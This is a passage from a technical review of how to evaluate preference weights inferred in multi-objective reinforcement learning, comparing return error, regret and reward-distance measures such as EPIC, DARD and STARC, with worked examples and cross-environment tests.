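If an evaluator values each policy with its own weights, the difference in utility is not regret. In Pair 1, the policy for the true weights has a utility of 88.25 with a treasure weight of 0.75, and the policy for the inferred weights has a utility of 53.93 with a treasure weight of 0.51. Both submarines make the same trip and bring back the same treasure, so the difference of 34.3 comes entirely from the weights.

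Scoring each policy with its own weights can also make a worse inference look better. Pair 3 has a lower apparent error than Pair 2 (0.12 versus 0.93), but its true regret is 25 times larger.

It can even hide a mistake completely. Suppose the commuter chooses between a taxi, with a return of (−20, −10), and a train, with a return of (−5, −30). If the true weight on cost is 0.4, the commuter prefers the taxi, which has a utility of −14. If a method infers a cost weight of 0.64, the train becomes the better choice, and its utility under that weight is also −14. The difference between these two utilities is zero, but under the true weights the train has a utility of −20, so the regret is 6.

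Lu and colleagues did not state which weights they used for the second term of their 2023 utility measure, $|u_{\text{true}}-u_{\text{inference}}|$. They included the measure because two different sets of weights can deliver similar utilities, which supports using the true weights for both terms. With the true weights in both terms, the absolute value would be unnecessary if both policies were optimal.

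### Predicting people and serving them

Return error suits inferred weights that are used to predict what someone will do, and regret suits weights used to make decisions on their behalf. Lu and colleagues mention opponent modelling as one use for inferred preferences. A player in Item Gathering who wants to predict which items a rival will take doesn't care how satisfied the rival will be. A portfolio manager who hands over trading to an agent cares about the result and may not mind if the agent picks different stocks than the manager would have.

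The published averages for Traffic show how much the choice can matter. Suppose the demonstrator is Fast and Safe, with weights of 0.05 on steps, 0.47 on items, 0.47 on collisions and 0 on staying off the road. Suppose also that three inference methods each produce an agent that behaves like a different one of the other three patterns. The table compares each agent with the Fast and Safe agent. It leaves out wall bumps, which have a weight of only 0.01, and assumes the Fast and Safe agent is the best of the four under these weights, as the averages indicate.

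| The agent behaves like | Squared return error | Return error after scaling | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and Safe | 20.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Always Fast | 48.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Always Safe | 103.4 | 1.33 | 0.18 |

Always Safe is the worst inference by return error, scaled or not, but Always Fast is the worst by regret. A driver who expected the pedestrian to behave like Always Safe would not expect to meet them on the road. But an assistant that led the pedestrian on the detour around the road would do little harm. The pedestrian would lose 0.39 because the trip would take 7.7 more steps, and would gain back 0.21 by avoiding collisions. With an assistant that behaved like Always Fast, the pedestrian would lose 0.80 from 1.7 extra collisions per trip and gain only 0.34 from the time saved.

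Regret does not measure differences in an objective whose true weight is zero. If the demonstrator puts no weight on time spent on the road, an agent could spend twice as many steps there as the demonstrator would and still have zero regret, as long as nothing else changed. That is correct if only the demonstrator's preferences matter. But other road users may care about the extra steps, and the evaluator needs the full return vectors to detect them.

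Even the return vectors are too coarse for some predictions. Someone trying to intercept a submarine needs to know which of several equally short routes it will take, so the evaluator should compare the positions the two agents visit.

### When utility is not a weighted sum

Some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum. Yang and colleagues mention two alternatives that researchers have tried: the minimum over all objectives and the number of objectives that exceed a threshold. Regret still makes sense if the evaluator knows the demonstrator's utility function $u$. It is the best achievable utility under $u$ minus the utility of the policy chosen using the inferred preferences. But the upper bound derived above no longer applies, because its derivation assumes that utility is linear in the weights.

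Regret is especially useful when an inference method assumes a weighted sum and the demonstrator doesn't use one. In the older, non-convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, suppose a demonstrator wants a treasure worth at least 70 as soon as possible. They fetch the treasure worth 74 in seventeen moves, a choice that isn't optimal under any preference weights. If a method infers weights that lead to the treasure worth 124 in nineteen moves, the squared return error is 2,504. The regret is small, though, because the demonstrator still gets a large enough treasure and loses only two moves.

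With random outcomes, the evaluator also has to decide whether to apply the utility function to each episode and average the results, or to average the returns first and apply it once. The two are known as expected scalarised returns and scalarised expected returns:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ is the total reward vector from one episode. The two are equal when the utility is a weighted sum, but they can differ widely for other utilities.

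Suppose a commuter has to be at work within 25 minutes. One route always takes 20 minutes, and another takes 10 or 30 with equal probability. Both average 20 minutes, so the return error between them is zero, and both meet the deadline if the evaluator applies it to the averages. But on the second route, the commuter is late about half the time. When each outcome matters separately, as it does for this commuter, the evaluator should apply the utility function to each episode. This requires recording the total rewards from every episode, not just the averages.

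### Measures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on learning preference weights judge their results in several different ways, and regret is not yet a standard measure among them.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, address nearly the same task as the methods compared above. Their method groups unlabelled demonstrations from several experts, then learns a set of weights for each group and the constraints shared by all experts, which are the places none of them may enter. They tested it on a small grid with two simulated experts, one that prefers walking on grass and one that prefers rocks. They compared the true and learned weights in a bar chart and reported that the method found each expert's preferred terrain. They scored the inferred constraints numerically, but they calculated neither regret nor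 return error for the weights.

Shah and colleagues also measured how probable the demonstrations were under the learned model. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration was −203.70 with two sets of weights and −203.73 with one. They describe the improvement as statistically significant, but it is very small given that the two experts like different terrain. Running an agent on the single set of weights and calculating each expert's regret would have shown how much each loses by sharing it.

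Task success is another common measure. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to write several reward signals for a robot, then fits their weights to human preferences. It judges the outcome mainly by how often the robot completes tasks such as unlocking a door or opening a window. Success rate is closer to what users care about than weight error is, but a robot can open a window every time and still trade speed against energy use in a way the user would not have chosen. *Learning What Matters Now* also relies on performance.

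Two further papers start from human comparisons but learn the reward signals instead of the weights. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) train an agent to maximise the expected weighted return for weights they supply, and compare it with a second agent trained on the true rewards. The difference in utility between the two agents would be the regret if the evaluator scored both with the true rewards and the second agent were optimal. Mu and colleagues report that their agent did better than the second agent in an energy-management task and a driving task. If they scored both agents with the true rewards, the second agent can't have been optimal, so it would be a poor baseline for regret.

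Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. They prove bounds on the KL divergence between the true and learned probabilities of each answer. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call this kind of measure predictive. It measures how well a model predicts a person's answers, not how much utility the person would lose if an agent acted on what it had learned.

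## Allowing for imperfect policies and random outcomes

The definitions of return error and regret assume that the best policy for each set of weights is available. In practice, the evaluator compares two trained policies, either of which may fall short of the best, and estimates their returns from a limited number of episodes. The score therefore depends on the training algorithm and chance as well as the inference.

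Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and scoring the policy with the true reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that a low score may mean that the learned reward is wrong, or only that the optimiser failed.

### Signs of a poor optimiser

One sign of an imperfect policy is that two weights in the same region lead to different returns. In Pair 1, treasure weights of 0.75 and 0.51 both make the treasure worth 124 the best choice. But at 0.51 that treasure has a utility of 53.93 and the one worth 122 has 53.89, so an optimiser can easily choose the wrong one. The squared return error is then 8 instead of 0 and the regret is 1, even though the inferred weight is in the right region.

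Even a perfect optimiser can show the same symptom when the treasure weight is exactly 1. Time then has no weight, so without discounting, a submarine that wanders for 500 moves before fetching the treasure worth 124 has the same utility as one that goes straight there. The return error between them is very large, but the regret is zero.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found a large effect of this kind in a simulation where an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls. They trained some policies on the true reward and others on a version that also rewards progress towards the goal without changing which policies are best. The first group averaged 9.61 on the true reward and the second averaged 12.0, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.20, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The second reward was probably easier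 to learn from.

Another sign is negative regret, where the inferred weights appear to give the user higher utility than the true ones. Suppose the true treasure weight is 0.4 and the inferred one is 0.45. Both should lead to the treasure worth 122, which has a utility of 38.6 for this demonstrator. If training on the inferred weight reaches that treasure but training on the true weight ends at the treasure worth 116, with a utility of 38.0, the measured regret is −0.6.

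Gleave and colleagues learned a reward function from comparisons of trajectories in one maze, then trained policies on it in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Measured by the true reward, these policies averaged −5.04, while policies trained on the true reward averaged −6.59. Each average covers nine training runs.

The evaluator should keep the signs of the regrets when averaging them. Replacing negative regrets with zero, or taking absolute values, as Lu and colleagues did in their 2023 utility measure, gives even a perfect inference a positive average error, because accidental gains no longer offset accidental losses.

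### The regret bound with an imperfect optimiser

The upper limit on regret derived earlier assumed that both policies were the best for their weights. To drop that assumption, let $\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\mathbf{w}}$ be the return vector of the policy that the optimiser actually finds for the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The optimiser error is the utility it misses out on:

$$\epsilon_{\mathbf{w}}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{V}^{\mathbf{w}}-\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\mathbf{w}}\big)$$

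The error for the inferred weights, $\epsilon_{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}$, has the same definition with $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ in place of $\mathbf{w}$. Under the inferred weights, no policy can beat the trained one by more than $\epsilon_{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}$, and that includes the policy trained on the true weights. Under the true weights, no policy can beat the one trained on them by more than $\epsilon_{\mathbf{w}}$. These two facts put limits on the measured regret from both sides:

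$$-\epsilon_{\mathbf{w}}\;\le\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\mathbf{w}}-\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}\big)\;\le\;(\mathbf{w}-\hat{\mathbf{w}})\cdot\big(\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\mathbf{w}}-\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}\big)+\epsilon_{\hat{\mathbf{w}}}$$

In the Pair 1 example, the optimiser error for the inferred weight is 53.93 − 53.89 = 0.04. The inner product is 0.24 × 2 + 0.24 × 2 = 0.96, so the upper limit is 0.04 + 0.96 = 1.00, which equals the measured regret. An error of less than 0.1% under the inferred weights therefore becomes a loss 25 times as large for the demonstrator under the true weights. A good score on the weights an agent was trained on does not guarantee that the optimiser contributes little to regret.

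Because of the lower limit, negative regret can help diagnose a poor optimiser. A measured regret of −0.6 means that the optimiser's policy for the true weights fell at least 0.6 short of the best possible return. The user's loss relative to the best possible policy is the measured regret plus $\epsilon_{\mathbf{w}}$, so the measured regret understates that loss.

### Using one agent for both inference and scoring

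The optimiser's mistakes are harder to notice when the same agent supplies both the inference method's training data and the policies for the test. For example, if the evaluator compares returns by running the weight-conditioned agent that DWPI learned from, the agent's mistakes can cancel out.

Suppose the agent never learned to fetch the treasure worth 122 and goes to the one worth 116 for every treasure weight from 0.2 to 0.5. A network trained on its behaviour receives the same demonstration for all those weights and infers their average, 0.35. If the demonstrator's true weight is 0.3, the agent fetches the treasure worth 116 under both the true and inferred weights, so the return error and the regret are both zero. A competent optimiser would go to the treasure worth 122 under the inferred weight, so the correct squared return error is 45 and the correct regret is 0.3.

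Other inference methods carry the same risk. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers a person's weights by finding those that make the demonstrated actions most probable under its own weight-conditioned policy. If that policy is more cautious than its weights call for, the method may infer too little weight on safety to compensate. The policy would then imitate the person well despite the wrong weights. The projection method and MWAL already match returns as they search, so scoring their final agent by its returns largely repeats the search criterion.

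A circular test is still useful in practice if the inferred weights will only ever be settings for that one agent, because the user will get whatever that agent does with them. Passing the test shows that the weights steer the agent correctly, but not that they describe the demonstrator's preferences.

### Retraining from scratch

To avoid this circularity, the evaluator needs policies from an independent optimiser. In a small environment with known rules, exact planning can compute the best policy for any weights, so the optimiser error is zero. In larger environments, the evaluator can discard the original agent and train new ones from random starting points, preferably with a different algorithm.

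Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function and a policy together. In the training maze, the policies learned this way earned returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the two learned rewards earned only −27.3 and −30.7.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied these failures in more detail in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned reward functions from simulated preferences between short stretches of behaviour by an agent they call the sampler, which trains on the reward function while it is being learned. They then froze each reward function, trained a new agent (the relearner) on it, and scored both agents with the true reward.

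In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied the sampler's total training time and kept the number of preference comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five relearners on each. Samplers with more training achieved higher returns, but the relearners achieved lower returns. Anyone who looked only at the sampler would have concluded that the extra training improved the reward function.

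McKinney and colleagues suspect that the well-trained sampler produced too many examples of good running and too few of the stages leading up to it, so the reward function gave little guidance to an agent that was just starting to learn. Their experiments don't establish this, and the same trend did not appear in a small grid world.

Preference weights are probably less fragile than learned reward functions. In both sets of experiments, a neural network had to learn the whole reward function, whereas an inference method for known objectives estimates only a few weights and cannot create a spurious reward in an unvisited part of the environment. Retraining is still worthwhile because it is the most direct way to test whether the weights work with any agent other than the one used to infer them.

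### Scoring the true weights against themselves

Two agents trained separately on the same weights rarely achieve the same returns. The evaluator can measure this variation by training two separate groups of agents on the true weights and computing the return error and regret between the groups. This baseline is the score that perfectly inferred weights would get. If the inferred weights score no worse, the test gives no evidence that they are wrong.

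The number of training runs usually matters more than the number of episodes per run. If average returns vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and individual episodes vary within a run with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$, then the average over $m$ runs of $n$ episodes each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{mn}$$

If the standard deviation is 2 between training runs and 5 between episodes, the average return over five runs of 100 episodes has a variance of 0.85. Running ten times as many episodes per run only reduces it to 0.805, while twenty runs of 25 episodes, the same 500 episodes in total, reduce it to 0.25. Running thousands of episodes with a single agent therefore gives a precise average for that agent but not for the weights. It is still tempting to do this because running episodes usually takes much less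 compute than training.

To reduce optimiser error, an evaluator can keep only the best run for each set of weights. The evaluator must compare runs using the weights they were trained on. Choosing the run for the inferred weights by its utility under the true weights would give the inference an advantage that no real user could provide. The evaluator should also score the chosen run on new episodes, since the selection favours runs that were lucky on the old ones.

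The evaluator can also pool all the trained policies and select the one with the highest weighted return under each set of weights. In the Pair 1 example, the pool contains returns of (−19, 124) and (−17, 122). The first has the higher weighted return under both 0.75 and 0.51, so the regret is correctly zero. With exact returns, regret cannot be negative, because the policy selected under the true weights is the best in the same pool by those weights. A mistake can still go unnoticed if a policy is missing from the pool, as it can when the evaluator computes a convex coverage set.

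### Noise in the returns

Chance affects return error and regret differently. Return error squares each difference, so positive and negative accidents both increase it. If two policies have true average returns $V_1$ and $V_2$ on some objective, and the evaluator runs each for $n$ episodes, the expected squared difference between the measured averages is

$$(V_1-V_2)^2+\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n}$$

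where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the return from one episode. The second term is the noise floor. It remains even when the two policies are identical. With standard deviations of 5 and 100 episodes each, it is 25/100 + 25/100 = 0.5. Each objective adds its own noise floor, and noisier objectives add more.

In Item Gathering, the squared distance between the Fair and Generous agents was only about 0.03. If the steps per episode had a standard deviation of 5, the evaluator would need about 1,700 episodes per policy just to lower the noise floor to the size of the real difference. The 10,000 episodes that Källström and Heintz ran would lower the noise floor to 0.005.

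The evaluator can estimate the variances from the recorded episodes and subtract the noise floor from the error. The corrected error will sometimes be negative for a nearly perfect inference, and the evaluator should keep these negative values when averaging over many inferences.

Regret has no such floor, because it is a signed difference. For two identical policies, it averages zero over repeated tests, but any single test can be well off. The number of episodes per policy needed to detect a utility difference $d$ is roughly

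$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of utility from one episode. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the policies are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of size $d$. With a standard deviation of 5, detecting a difference of 1 takes about 392 episodes per policy. With 100 episodes, the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect is about 2.

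In 2023, Lu and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each set of weights. Whether that was enough in Traffic depends on the spread of utilities, which they don't report. For a Fast and Safe demonstrator, an agent that behaves like Slow and Safe has a regret of 0.14. Detecting that regret reliably with 100 episodes would require the standard deviation of utility to be below about 0.35. A single collision lowers this demonstrator's utility by 0.47, so the actual standard deviation could easily be higher.

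Using the same random seeds for both policies can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. In Traffic, for example, both agents then meet the same cars at the same starting positions and speeds. A difficult episode is difficult for both, so much of the random variation cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one policy's utility from the other's. If the two policies' utilities have correlation $\rho$ across these paired episodes, the required number of episodes is multiplied by $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator needs about 78 episodes instead of 392, and the noise floor of the return error falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

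Sharing seeds between agents works best when the environment draws its random numbers at the start of an episode. If it draws them during the episode, two agents that act differently may soon use the same numbers for different events, and sharing seeds then stops helping. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence avoids much of this problem. Seeds should be shared only for scoring. The training runs need different seeds because they are meant to show how much training results vary.

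### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Another way to avoid optimiser error is to compare reward functions without training policies. The weighted sum of the reward signals, $R_{\mathbf{w}}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, is a reward function, and some distances between reward functions can be computed without optimising a policy for either. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) use one such distance to choose which questions to ask a user, so that they avoid asking about differences in weights that hardly matter.

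Reward functions can't be compared just by subtracting one from another, because very different functions can have the same best policies. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives every state a number. When the discounted rewards are summed over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. A good distance between reward functions has to ignore both kinds of change.

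Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), by Gleave and colleagues, first removes shaping by adjusting each reward for the average rewards available from the two states involved:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $S$ and $S'$ are random states, and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance doesn't depend on the scale of either reward function, and it runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

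Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times the EPIC distance. The constant grows with the size of the rewards, with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and with a factor $K$ that measures how poorly the chosen transitions cover those of the optimal policies. If the transitions are evenly spread, $K$ is only guaranteed to be at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. This limit is 48,400 on a grid the size of Convex Deep Sea Treasure, so the bound on regret can be far too loose to use as an estimate.

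The distance was still a good predictor in their training maze. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one produced policies that earned −5.47 and −5.57, while the two that failed in retraining were at 0.57 and 0.78. But the distance depends on the transitions used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with a false goal that random movement rarely reaches. With transitions from random movement, its distance was 0.017, yet policies trained on it earned −30.4. Adding an expert's transitions, which help the sample reach past the wall, raised the distance to 0.40.

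EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room, where a learned reward function can return meaningless values. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), by Wulfe and colleagues, removes shaping using transitions that a model of the environment predicts are possible, or nearly so. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 versus 0.182), although policies trained on the preference reward earned 32.8 and those trained on the regression reward earned 82.3. DARD correctly rated the regression reward as closer (0.050 versus 0.064). Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on regret, and they warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward.

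*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces Standardised Reward Comparison, a family of distances between reward functions. These distances ignore differences in scale, in shaping, and in how reward is divided among the possible results of an action, provided the expected reward is the same. One version does this by computing how much a fixed policy, such as random movement, would earn from each state.

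STARC has the strongest guarantee of the three. Its distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for small worst-case regret. The worst case is taken over all switches between policies that don't lower return under the second reward function, not just the switch between two optimal policies. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret between optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

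Estimated STARC distances also have a noise floor. In the robot-arm environment, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, when the correct value is 0. They could still rank reward functions by distance because the estimates for the other reward functions were higher. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that working out what a policy earns from each state can take nearly as much computation as training one. They also find EPIC and DARD unreliable when few transitions are available, and propose a variant with extra averaging terms for such cases.

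### What these distances mean for preference weights

For known objectives, the calculation is much simpler. In all three measures the adjustment is linear, so the evaluator can adjust each objective's reward signal once and then combine the results with any weights. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the covariance matrix of the adjusted signals, the correlation between the rewards for the true and inferred weights is

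$$\rho=\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{w}}\;\sqrt{\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}}}$$

This is cosine alignment corrected for how much each objective varies and how the objectives vary together. It doesn't depend on the units of the rewards, because rescaling a reward and converting the weights to match changes at most the overall scale of the combined reward.

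A simplified version of Convex Deep Sea Treasure illustrates the correction. If we treat the task as a single choice among the ten optimal outcomes, there is no shaping to remove, and we can correlate the ten utilities under the true weights with those under the inferred weights.

| | True and inferred treasure weight | Distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ | Squared return error | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
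| Pair 1 | 0.75 and 0.51 | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0.11 and 0.12 | 0.123 | 65 | 0.002 |
| Pair 3 | 0.05 and 0.06 | 0.032 | 1,093 | 0.023 |
| Pair 4 | 1.00 and 0.42 | 0.043 | 8 | 0.016 |

Unlike weight error, this distance correctly rates Pair 1 as the best inference. The distance for Pair 1 is still above zero because the two weights rank some gambles differently. For example, a gamble with a 99.5% chance of the treasure worth 124 and a 0.5% chance of the treasure worth 1 is better than a guaranteed treasure worth 122 when the weight is 0.75, but worse when the weight is 0.51.

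Pair 2 has the largest distance of the four, although its regret is tiny. Near a treasure weight of 0.11, the extra time and the extra treasure almost cancel out, so a small change in weight reorders many outcomes. At 0.11 the treasure worth 1 is better than the one worth 122, and at 0.12 it is worse. This doesn't affect a submarine that goes to the best treasure under its weights, but it could matter a lot if only those two treasures were available. The distance measures agreement about all policies, good and bad, so an evaluator who cares only about the best policy in one environment should use regret.

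### Failures that only retraining reveals

A small distance between reward functions doesn't guarantee that an optimiser will do equally well on both. In the bouncing-balls experiment, EPIC and DARD both correctly assigned a distance of zero between the true reward and its reshaped version, yet policies trained on the reshaped version achieved higher returns.

McKinney and colleagues argue for more retraining tests for similar reasons. In one of their grid worlds, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The sampler rarely left that room, so the reward function was learned from little data about the outer room and sometimes wrongly assigned it a very high reward. As a result, some relearners earned almost nothing, while others did much better than their samplers. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures but hardly changed the samplers' performance, so testing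 only the samplers would not have revealed the failures or the benefit of averaging.

A reward distance can also increase without retrained agents performing worse. In a smaller grid world, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but the relearners did not get noticeably worse. The reward function had apparently deteriorated in ways that did not change the best policy in that environment. An evaluator with many candidate weights could use a reward distance to screen them all, then retrain agents for the ones that will be used.

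## Testing whether the result holds in other environments

The main objection to judging inferred weights by returns is that return error and regret describe only the environment in which the evaluator measures them. Another environment usually has different corner weights, so two sets of weights that lead to the same behaviour in the first environment may lead to different behaviour in the second.

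In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the true and inferred treasure weights in Pair 1, 0.75 and 0.51, both lead the submarine to the treasure worth 124, so the regret is zero. Suppose a larger sea adds an eleventh treasure to the same ten, worth 152 and 49 moves away. It takes 30 more moves to reach than the treasure worth 124 and is worth 28 more units, which creates a new corner weight at 30/58, or about 0.517. The submarine now goes to the eleventh treasure under the true weight but still stops at the treasure worth 124 under the inferred weight, so the regret rises to 13.5. Pair 2, with weights of 0.11 and 0.12, still has a regret of 0.01 in the larger sea.

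### Two tasks for one robot

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same problem with the driving robot described earlier, whose user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one. The robot follows Dubins paths, made up of straight lines and circular arcs, and can choose its turning radius within limits. Smoothness depends on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

The weight on path length is 0.4 in inference A and 0.6 in inference B, so their weight errors are equal. The regrets given earlier came from a single task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora then moved the goal and kept all the weights the same.

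| Weights used | Utility, first goal | Regret, first goal | Utility, second goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Inference A | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Inference B | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

Inference A is better for the first task and inference B for the second, so an evaluator who tested only one task would pick the wrong inference for the other.

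The published table for the second goal gives inference B a relative reward of 0.1. This is probably a misprint for 1, since B earns the same utility as the true weights and the table lists its regret as 0. The tables also list the mean squared error of the true weights against themselves as 0.01, but it should be 0.

The ranking of the two inferences reverses because the user's utility depends on the inferred weights differently in each task. Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted this relationship for five users, and the curves for the two tasks were very different.

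### How bad the worst case can be

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove two theorems about worst cases. The first, mentioned earlier, is that unless alignment is perfect, it puts no limit on how much utility the user could lose.

In a sea with only two treasures, where the further one takes 23 more moves and is worth 177 more, the corner weight is 23/200, or 0.115. This lies between Pair 2's true weight of 0.11 and its inferred weight of 0.12. The regret is 0.005 × 200 = 1. Multiplying both differences by 1,000 leaves the corner weight unchanged but raises the regret to 1,000.

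This is consistent with the earlier upper limit on regret, which guarantees that small weight errors cause little regret only where returns can't differ much. The theorem also covers environments where returns differ enormously.

The second theorem shows that even if an inference earns nearly all the achievable utility in a training task, there are test tasks in which its share is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, the inference in Pair 1 earns 100% of the achievable utility in Convex Deep Sea Treasure. Suppose another sea has a treasure worth 1 that is one move away and a treasure worth 401 that is 601 moves away. For the demonstrator, whose weight is 0.75, the far treasure has a utility of 150.5 and the near one 0.5. A submarine acting on the inferred weight of 0.51 fetches the near treasure, so it earns 0.3% of the achievable utility.

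### How well training results predict test results

Wilde and Alonso-Mora reused the three robots from their experiments on alignment to see how often such failures occur. The mobile robot has three objectives: path length, smoothness and distance from people. The simulated car has four, which concern its speed, distance from another vehicle, lane and orientation. The robot arm has eight, which describe the drink it picks and how it moves over a plate and a stove.

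For each robot, they used one task for training and others for testing. They calculated the relative reward of the same 100 random weight vectors in every task and measured the correlation between the training and test results. The table shows averages over many users and tasks, next to those for cosine alignment. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

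| | Mobile robot | Simulated car | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and reward, Pearson | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alignment and reward, Spearman | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training and test reward, Pearson | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Training and test reward, Spearman | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Lowest and highest Pearson for training and test reward | −0.50, 0.97 | −0.57, 0.90 | −0.21, 1.00 |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that reward in training does not reliably predict reward elsewhere. For all three robots, the correlation was negative in some cases, so inferences with higher training rewards tended to do worse in the test task.

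Even so, an evaluator who can test in only one environment gains little by going back to weight error. Alignment is the same in every task, so its correlation with reward also shows how well it predicts performance in a new task. In the table, training reward and alignment predict that performance about equally well for the mobile robot, and training reward predicts it better for the car and the arm.

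These correlations may be higher than they would be among good methods alone. Wilde and Alonso-Mora did not run any inference method, and their random weight vectors include many that no reasonable method would return. Correlations usually weaken when only the better candidates remain. The planning problems were also fairly simple, and they don't establish what makes some tasks transfer better than others.

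### When the weights themselves matter

Recovering the weights accurately matters if someone will reuse them in environments that nobody can test in advance, or if people will read them as a statement of what someone values. For example, a hospital might want to know how much importance its doctors give to waiting time when they allocate kidneys. If the hospital puts the answer in a report and doesn't use it to train an agent, there are no returns to compare.

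Anyone who reads weights this way needs to know each reward's units and the full range of weights that fit the demonstrations.

Demonstrations from several environments can narrow the range. If someone who fetches the treasure worth 124 also chose between two treasures with a corner weight of 0.7, their choice would show which side of 0.7 their weight is on. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. Those proofs apply to demonstrators who choose partly at random, so the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the alternatives.

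In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) report weight error alongside average and worst-case regret, which few papers do. They simulated an algorithm that learns how a person would choose between candidates for, say, a kidney transplant. Each candidate has five features, scored from 0 to 1, and the person's true weights are how much each feature counts to them. The algorithm infers these weights by asking the person to choose between pairs of candidates.

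The algorithm assumes that the person can always decide, apart from some random noise. But Flanigan and Si's simulated people were sometimes indifferent or torn, and then answered in one of three ways: by tossing a coin, by going with their most important feature that clearly favoured one candidate, or by picking the candidate most like themselves. Flanigan and Si repeated the simulation with 40 sets of true weights for each way of answering.

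The inferred weights were quite inaccurate in all three cases, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Flanigan and Si then used the weights to pick the best of five candidates. They measured average regret over 300 random groups, as a share of the typical utility gap between a group's best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest loss in any possible group, as a share of the largest possible gap.

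| How the person answers when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each group of candidates is like a new environment with its own options. In most groups the inferred weights lead to the best candidate or one nearly as good, but in a few they lead to a much worse one. An evaluator who saw only the average regret would probably accept all three sets of weights.

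The coin tossers have the lowest average regret but not the lowest worst-case regret. Flanigan and Si explain that when people follow their most important feature, the algorithm overweights features that do matter to them, which limits the regret. Coin tosses push the weights in no particular direction, and the worst-case regret comes from the group of candidates for which the resulting error is most harmful.

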